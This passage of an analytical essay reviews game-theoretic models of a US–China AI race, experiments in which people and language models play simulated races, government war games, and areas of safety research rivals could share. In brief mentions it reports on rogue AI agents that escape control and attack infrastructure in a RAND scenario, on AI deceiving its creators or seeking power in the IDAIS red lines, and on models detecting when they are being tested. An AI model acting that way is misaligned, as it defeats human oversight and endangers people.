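Lowering W from 1 to 0.7, so that a safe loser still gets 0.3, makes a large difference. The thresholds at parity fall to 0.81 and 5.91. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard now joins a pause once C reaches 1.65, so at C = 2 the two states move from a certain race to a trust dilemma. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard joins only once C reaches 2.19, so at C = 2 it still races. A leader that wants a pause may therefore have to offer the laggard more than reassurance. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one such bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind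 of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning both sides do better by keeping it. In a related model of states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

More uncertainty (σ) also favors restraint, because speed then gives less of an advantage. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold at parity from 1.59 to 0.76. Here σ measures how far luck can overturn a lead. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always builds it.

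A larger problem is that the model assumes a "pause" ends with someone building a perfectly safe superintelligence, and the 0.50 for a mutual pause is an even chance of being the one to build it. A real moratorium might produce no superintelligence for decades, or end before anyone had made it safe, and either outcome would be worth less to a government that wants to win. The capability gap also has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether China's lag of about half a year corresponds to 0.05 or 0.2.

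Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising, and cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls and the national AI safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it does not show that any government has reached the threshold. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

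### Keeping AI in step with safety research

A country has options between racing and stopping. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing frontier AI no faster than safety work and institutions can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when rivals would do this out of self-interest. They model two profit-maximising firms, and suggest only in a footnote that the results might apply to the United States and China.

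At every moment, each of the two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The more capable firm sets the capability frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and its probability per unit of time (the hazard) may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

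A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. If both firms advance at the same speed a, their profits grow at a(α − β). Suppose both firms start at the safety threshold and discount future profits at rate r. Profits that start at 1 and grow at rate x are then worth 1/(r − x).

- If both firms pace at speed g, there is no risk and profits grow at g(α − β). Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
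- If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a constant hazard λ acts as extra discounting. Racing is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, that is, when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β). This simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), so the hazard λ must be at least as large as the growth both firms give up by pacing.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 and pacing is worth 0.40. Racing is worth 0.44 at a hazard of 0.25 and 0.36 at a hazard of 0.75.

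There is a second cutoff, because a firm may prefer mutual pacing and still refuse to slow down alone. Take a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g for a moment, the leader avoids the hazard λ but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress costs it the same either way, so β drops out. Slowing alone pays only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. This gives three regions:

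- Below (1 − g)(α − β), mutual racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria, much as in a trust dilemma.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a policy of always racing is not.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth to stay in step with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. As rivalry intensifies and β approaches α, the gains from racing together vanish and the lower cutoff falls towards zero, while the upper one does not change. Fierce rivals therefore have the most to gain from an agreement to pace, but each still has reason to race if the other does.

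A leading country would find two features of the equilibrium hard to accept. The leader has to give up its lead by waiting at the safety threshold until the follower catches up. The firms must also act early, because once the frontier is far enough above the threshold, they would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, and both race even when the hazard is high.

The firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold lies, which no real company or government knows. They consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to society, as a government presumably would. But the model has no single prize for finishing first. A government that expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage has more reason to cheat than these firms do.

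### Does openness make a race safer?

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, after a delay. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can build up a lead before its rival finds out. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the delay is. If the hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing can stop being an equilibrium when the delay is long. In the numerical example with a constant hazard of 0.75, pacing is worth 0.40. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once, and its value approaches 0.44 as the delay grows, so the agreement holds only if the delay is shorter than about 0.27 units of the model's time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

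This seems to contradict Armstrong's result that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains part of the difference. In its model, states still choose between safety and speed, but the highest score does not always win. Openness shows states either that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut corners on safety. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. If a tiny lead settles the race and the rivals are very hostile, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy. In less decisive races, openness is safer. Decisiveness is the inverse of the σ used by Roussel and colleagues, and in both models races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less.

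Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the race was close and led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

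The rest of the difference comes from the timing of the choices. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what their rivals do, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have an agreement to enforce, and the threat to resume racing works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. In theory, then, it is safer to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement than to publish everyone's capabilities when there is no agreement.

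Even reliable monitoring may stop helping near the end of a race. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a leader has time to be careful while monitoring shows that its rival is years away. But a laggard that learns through monitoring that the leader is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Can a catastrophe be too widely shared to deter?

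In some models, even a very large danger does not stop a race, because a state that holds back suffers just as much from a disaster its rival causes.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the clearest model of the choice between restraint and acceleration. The first country to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Each country either keeps to a baseline speed or accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

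Accelerating alone is therefore worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual restraint is stable and the game is a coordination game, much like the trust dilemma. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the threshold is c = 2.

Mutual acceleration remains stable however large the loss c becomes. Once one country accelerates, both suffer c whatever the second country does, so restraint would not reduce the second country's loss and would lower its chance of finishing first.

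Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. These interim earnings matter more if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Suppose c is 1 in the example, so that a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If each country must pick one speed and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable if it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. That difference is small, but restraint may earn less than accelerating, since a company that speeds up usually expects to earn more. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate for good once the other does. It then needs only to earn more in the interim than mutual acceleration, provided that AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round.

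Tan studies the last moment of the race, when either side could deploy AGI. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, V its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a global catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. With π = 0.5, V = 5, I = 1 and D = 10, deploying is worth −3.5 and letting the rival deploy is worth −5. Both sides therefore rush to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from V = 2 to V = 12. A worse catastrophe widens the region, so if D rises to 100, it runs from V = 2 to V = 102.

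Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because in their model one side's restraint can prevent the catastrophe. A state that pauses alone at parity still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, the outcome is safe. When C is large enough, that chance is worth more than the higher chance of winning unsafely.

The disagreement is therefore about whether holding back lowers the total risk. Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that the rival will also wait. If the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, the catastrophe term cancels. It doesn't cancel if the rival is months behind, because the leader can use the time to make its own system safer, or if both sides would eventually deploy and each system adds its own danger. With two independent risks of 15%, the total is about 28%, and a state that holds back for good removes nearly half of it. The cancellation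 argument is strongest for evenly matched rivals at the end of a race, which is a good reason to reach an agreement before then.

Rivals can race even at an expected loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In Root's RAND games, repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike each made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when he added risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

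The models agree more closely about the prize. Restraint is easier when the loser keeps more, which corresponds to lower enmity in Armstrong's model, a lower W or a smaller difference between A and B. In Tan's model, sharing the gains equally removes the incentive to deploy first. With the numbers above and D at 10, promising the second country about 45% of the gains would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two sides together. Few governments would find that easy to promise, and the winner would have to keep the promise after winning.

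### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration is also competing for re-election on a four-year cycle, which can favour choices that harm the country in the long run. Leaders may also weigh a catastrophe differently from the people they govern. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, 63% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider how a country's type of regime affects the danger, but no model here includes a company lobbying its own government.

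Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about spreading their use. If so, the two countries don't have quite the same goal, and a limit on frontier development would set one back more than the other. They also suggest two possibilities that would weaken the case for racing. A country could gain by coming second and learning from the leader's mistakes, and minor accidents could set off a public backlash that slows the country going fastest.

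The largest omission is disagreement about how great the danger is. Suppose two equal states agree that racing would bring the same gain in speed, but one puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and the other at 1%. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the state that estimates 15% will match a pause if C is at least 1.59, while the state that estimates 1% will do so only if C is at least about 38. Even if both consider a catastrophe equally bad, they may be unable to agree on a pause. A promise to keep it would not help, because the state that sees less risk would rather race.

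Tan does model one kind of disagreement, in which each side believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an extra value of D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a government thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's 50%, the extra value is 1 when D is 10 and 10 when D is 100. Such a government therefore has more reason to deploy first if it fears a catastrophe more.

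All these models also assume that leaders calculate their best choice correctly and expect their rivals to do the same.

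## How do people behave in simulated AI races?

Experiments can partly test the assumption that players work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to race each other online. They preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely when their personal risk was higher, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect how safely they played. The data supported neither prediction. Exploratory analyses suggest that people respond to their rival's last move and to whether they are ahead or behind.

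### An online race between volunteers

Each volunteer ran one of two competing companies. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Companies also earned a small number of points each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the company that chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

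Playing Unsafe raised the risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the race. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback. The risk was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

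If both players stick to one choice throughout, these are the points a player can expect on average:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In the 10% version, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players each earn slightly more than two Safe players. With fixed choices, the other two versions are trust dilemmas. In the 90% version, two Safe players would each have earned nearly nine times as much as two Unsafe players. Yet people played Unsafe 56% of the time in both trust dilemmas, compared with 64% in the 10% version.

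The registered prediction concerned the 60% and 90% versions, in which people behaved almost identically. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the first results. In a direct comparison, unsafe play was significantly more common in the 10% version, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play was no longer significant in the main regressions, which control for nationality.

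Before the race, the researchers measured each volunteer's appetite for risk by having them choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict how often someone later played Unsafe.

### Reacting to a rival

The main regressions estimate how each factor changes the odds of playing Unsafe, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. For a player who was roughly level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

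The effect of position depended on what both players had just done. The next table combines coefficients from the fullest regression to show the change in the log odds of playing Unsafe for each step a player was ahead. A negative number means players who were further behind were more likely to play Unsafe.

| | Rival had just played Safe | Rival had just played Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player had just played Safe** | −0.296 | −0.078 |
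| **Player had just played Unsafe** | +0.170 | +0.205 |

After a round in which both players had played Safe, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57% (p = 0.048). After players had themselves played Unsafe, this pattern disappeared, and those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. The difference between the two numbers in the left-hand column, 0.466, has stronger statistical evidence behind it than either effect of position (p = 0.011). Perhaps people who had taken a risk and got ahead repeated what had worked. But people who like playing Unsafe will also tend to be ahead, because Unsafe is faster.

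The paper's title therefore overstates the result. Falling behind predicted more Unsafe play mainly among people who had just played Safe. In a simpler regression without interaction terms, position had no significant effect. The preregistered model also gave weaker results, with coefficients of 0.282 for the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and −0.286 for position (p = 0.064), both just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

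Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it later, though this effect was only marginally significant in the fullest regression. None of these results proves that one move caused the next, because each choice depended on all of both players' earlier moves. Pairing people with a computer following a fixed script would be a better test.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When the risk is low, always playing Unsafe does best. When it is high, the best strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The model fits the volunteers' choices best when earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread, so it is only weak evidence that people were following these strategies.

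The private risk is a more serious limit on what the experiment can show about AI. In the 90% version, a player whose rival always plays Unsafe does best by deliberately coming second. Playing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards earns an average of 16.6 points with no risk of a setback, while matching the rival throughout earns 6.8. No country could escape a worldwide AI catastrophe by coming second. If a setback hit both players, coming second would no longer avoid it, but playing Safe would also give less protection, because the rival could still ruin both. People might race either less or more in such a game.

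The volunteers were also individuals playing for £2, with an average age of 28, and they had no advisers and no way to negotiate an agreement. Their behaviour is some evidence that people may race even when mutual restraint would pay both of them more, but it is little evidence of how often governments would do so. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute.

### Language models in the same race

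In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the same game, with each model playing against a copy of itself at all three levels of risk. Han and Fernández Domingos were among the authors. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe play were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
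| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Models and people with similar average rates of Unsafe play could still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate, but its rival's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, was little help in predicting the model's. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while GPT-5-nano played it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did.

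The models were very sensitive to instructions about temperament. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human volunteers' appetite for risk, measured before the game, made almost no difference to their play.

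Wording mattered too, at least for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older Chinese model. Presenting the same game with a different story changed how often it played Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. In a comprehension test, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. The other models did not take this test, and stronger ones would probably do better. Five of the seven in the main comparison are small, cheap models, and none was its developer's best by December 2026.

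An official who asks an AI system whether to match a rival's risky move may therefore get an answer that depends on which model the office uses, or on whether an aide told it to act as a bold strategist. As a precaution, the official can sensibly ask several models, word the question in several ways, avoid telling the models what personality to adopt, and check that each can restate the situation correctly. However, Pham and colleagues tested models as players, not as advisers to people.

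Rivals may also react to the advice. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a war game over Taiwan in which a team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one run by people and one by AI. The China team backed down against the people but attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced the AI. The institute's analysis suggests that the AI council had signalled too plainly that it wanted to avoid confrontation. This was a single comparison using an AI system that is now old, and Americans played the Chinese side. Still, cautious advice can be unsafe if the other side mistakes it for weakness.

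### Exercises with officials

Policy exercises are less controlled than experiments but have more realistic players. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, groups of ten to sixteen people spend two hours acting as the US president's senior security advisers in a crisis. RAND's Rich Girven says the series has run 52 times, using nine scenarios, with players from government, research and the technology industry.

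*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to an AI race. In six runs, players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

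Players often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who were more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

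This fits the race models and suggests that a president could get opposite recommendations depending on which advisers were present. But the players were all on the American side, and China appeared only in their briefings. Predd and colleagues can therefore show what might lead American advisers to favour an entente, but not whether China would accept one.

*Intelligence Rising*, an older game, includes a team for China. Players represent governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years, and concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force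 to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.

The organisers who noticed these patterns also shape what happens. In a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The decision to block exports is some evidence about the players, who included former officials, but the higher risk of war was the moderator's judgement.

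In another RAND scenario, players faced a threat that the United States and China would share. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players learn only in the second half that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it out. Of the 50 participants in four runs, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

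Players' views on cooperation depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They could not easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first days might turn a common emergency into a confrontation. Players therefore wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also identified steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

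Officials have taken part in several other exercises on shared dangers. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day event that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants included senior US officials.

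The European exercises of 2026 looked more closely at how cooperation would work in practice. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) brought together fifteen to twenty senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Then an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost most of their leverage. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They also debated whether to share information about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

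## Which safety work can rivals do together?

In RAND's Los Angeles exercise, players who blamed a rogue AI for the attack wanted to work with China at once. They would first have had to decide what they could safely tell Chinese engineers, because joint safety work can itself do harm. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may also show a rival how to get better performance from its own models. An inspector who visits a data centre sees how its owners guard it. A partner who helps write shared software can hide a flaw in it.

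### The nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the nuclear locks mentioned earlier. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains why it could do so safely. Both governments saw a clear benefit in avoiding an accident that might escalate, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing the warhead design or other sensitive information about the weapons.

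One argument against sharing safety devices was that they could make a rival's arsenal more useful, because a government that trusts the locks on its weapons can keep more of them ready to fire. Sharing made sense for Washington only if the danger of a Soviet accident outweighed this drawback.

In AI, it is often harder to separate safety methods from methods that improve performance. Developers made chatbots safer through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The same method made the models perform better, so no government could have shared it with a rival solely as a safety measure.

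### Where joint work is least risky

Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research may advance AI capabilities everywhere as a side effect.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may expose other national secrets. Researchers who study how AI could attack a power grid, for example, need to know the grid's weak points.
- It may give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a system.

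They then compare four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Main danger | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors learn about chips and security, or a partner plants a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Checking only agreed claims, and developing the tools in the open |
| Shared protocols | A country pushes standards that favour its own companies | Keeping to what both sides already know |
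| Research infrastructure | A partner tampers with shared systems or uses them to build more dangerous AI | Sharing general testing software, which reveals little |
| Evaluations | Testers reveal sensitive facts, or how to draw out a model's strongest performance | Choosing less sensitive subjects and hiding the test data |

Verification and protocols are the best candidates for cooperation between rivals. Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much compute a company used to train a model, and the result does not teach anyone how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limits what observers learn. Its members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but the aircraft carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

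Some checks would reveal more, because engineers may need detailed knowledge of the other side's hardware to build them into chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools as open-source software and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that Washington and Beijing were exploring incident alerts in September, and these would need a common definition of an incident. A protocol records what both sides already know, so it reveals little, but it can still serve one side's interests. World trade rules require countries to use international standards. Bucknall and colleagues regard misuse of this requirement as the exception, but they argue that it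 has helped Chinese actors justify making foreign companies in China follow standards that those actors had largely pushed through.

These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese panel might be more worried about inspections of data centres and less about evaluation methods. Bucknall and colleagues also leave benefits out of their comparison. This matters most for protocols, since one that is safe because it contains nothing new may also change little. The choice of subject within each area seems at least as important as the choice of area. For example, two countries can compare tests for false or biased answers with little risk, but comparing tests of cyberattack skills is much riskier.

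### When safety research makes AI stronger

The harder objection to joint work is that safety research speeds up AI development. Human feedback is one example, and evaluation has produced others. Testers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The instruction helps testers find the limits of a model's abilities, but developers have since put it into some of their products. Difficult tests can also speed up development, because companies compete to raise their scores on them.

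Cooperation can build up a rival's industry through people as well as methods. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015, a team at the laboratory introduced a neural network design that greatly advanced the field. American researchers also gained from that design, but a government concerned with relative gains would consider which country kept the expertise.

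The objection that joint research helps a rival is weaker when the results would be published anyway, because the rival could read them without taking part. American and Chinese scientists already publish together more than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, though most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

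A method that only the leader has is a different matter, because sharing it gives only the rival a new method. The race model of Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, can show when the leader should share it anyway. Suppose two evenly matched states are racing, and one has a safety method that cuts its own risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10%. Suppose also that the loser gets nothing and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If the state with the method keeps it secret, its expected payoff is 0.20. If it shares the method and still wins half the time, its expected payoff is 0.25.

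But suppose the method also makes the rival faster. If the state starts with a 50% chance of winning, it should share the method only if doing so lowers that chance by less than about 6 percentage points. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good, the limit rises to about 28 points. A government that takes the danger more seriously should therefore accept a larger drop, which helps explain why officials who agree on the facts of a proposed exchange may still disagree about whether to allow it.

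### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Joint work also requires the two governments to have similar concerns. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers who could read both languages went through the documents line by line, extracted 430 passages, and rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

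Among the risks, the two countries' documents overlapped strongly only on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about the AI they deal with. They also agreed strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and other interested groups. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and model testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability. The documents thus agreed more on ordinary product safety than on the catastrophic dangers that give rivals their strongest reason to cooperate.

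Chinese and American approaches to AI's role in chemical and biological weapons overlap moderately. In 2024, a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make such weapons, but a later draft dropped the passage. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. The American approach was to assess how much more a would-be attacker could do with a model than with the internet alone. A model that refused to name a hazardous chemical could pass the Chinese test but still fail the American one if it helped a user through a difficult laboratory procedure.

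Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss which dangerous abilities to test for and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave reliability and other commercial safety issues to standards bodies, and newer ideas such as compute thresholds to unofficial dialogues. This fits the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues better than it first appears, because two governments can agree on what to test, and on how bad a result must be before someone acts, without showing each other the tests.

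The comparison is dated because its documents are from April 2024 or earlier. About 85% of the American passages come from the executive branch, especially President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has rescinded. The researchers settled their ratings by discussion and did not formally measure how often they agreed. They also point out that dialogue would not necessarily do the most good in areas of common ground.

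### What scientists have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than the documents did. After a two-day meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The state-linked Chinese institute that had tested for hazardous chemicals took part, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes for AI safety or security. Nobody from CAISI, their American counterpart, is on the list of contributors.

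The Consensus sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures. The last of these became a separate area in 2026, after a rise in accidents and misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Among its recommendations are:

- harder tests of cyberattack abilities and faster repair of software flaws;
- studies of how much AI would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA;
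- training methods that remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models in a way that users cannot easily reverse;
- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

A companion report on AI agents adds ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

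The document describes research as an area "of mutual interest" when developers run little risk by sharing it. Its list includes certain verification methods, risk-management standards, risk evaluations and thresholds for unacceptable risk. It compares this work to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information because any crash makes passengers more nervous about flying. The comparison suits companies better than governments, because a more dependable Chinese model might also work better in a weapon, whereas a safer Airbus does not threaten American security. The document cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of its list, although they considered evaluations one of the more difficult areas for cooperation.

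Chinese and Western scientists also meet in a smaller and more political forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began near Oxford in October 2023. Its founders were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The statement from the first meeting, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, urged governments to "rein in reckless competition."

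The scientists made more specific demands at later meetings. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposed prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help build weapons of mass destruction. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting that September, called for emergency agreements between states and more research on verification. The 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception by AI systems.

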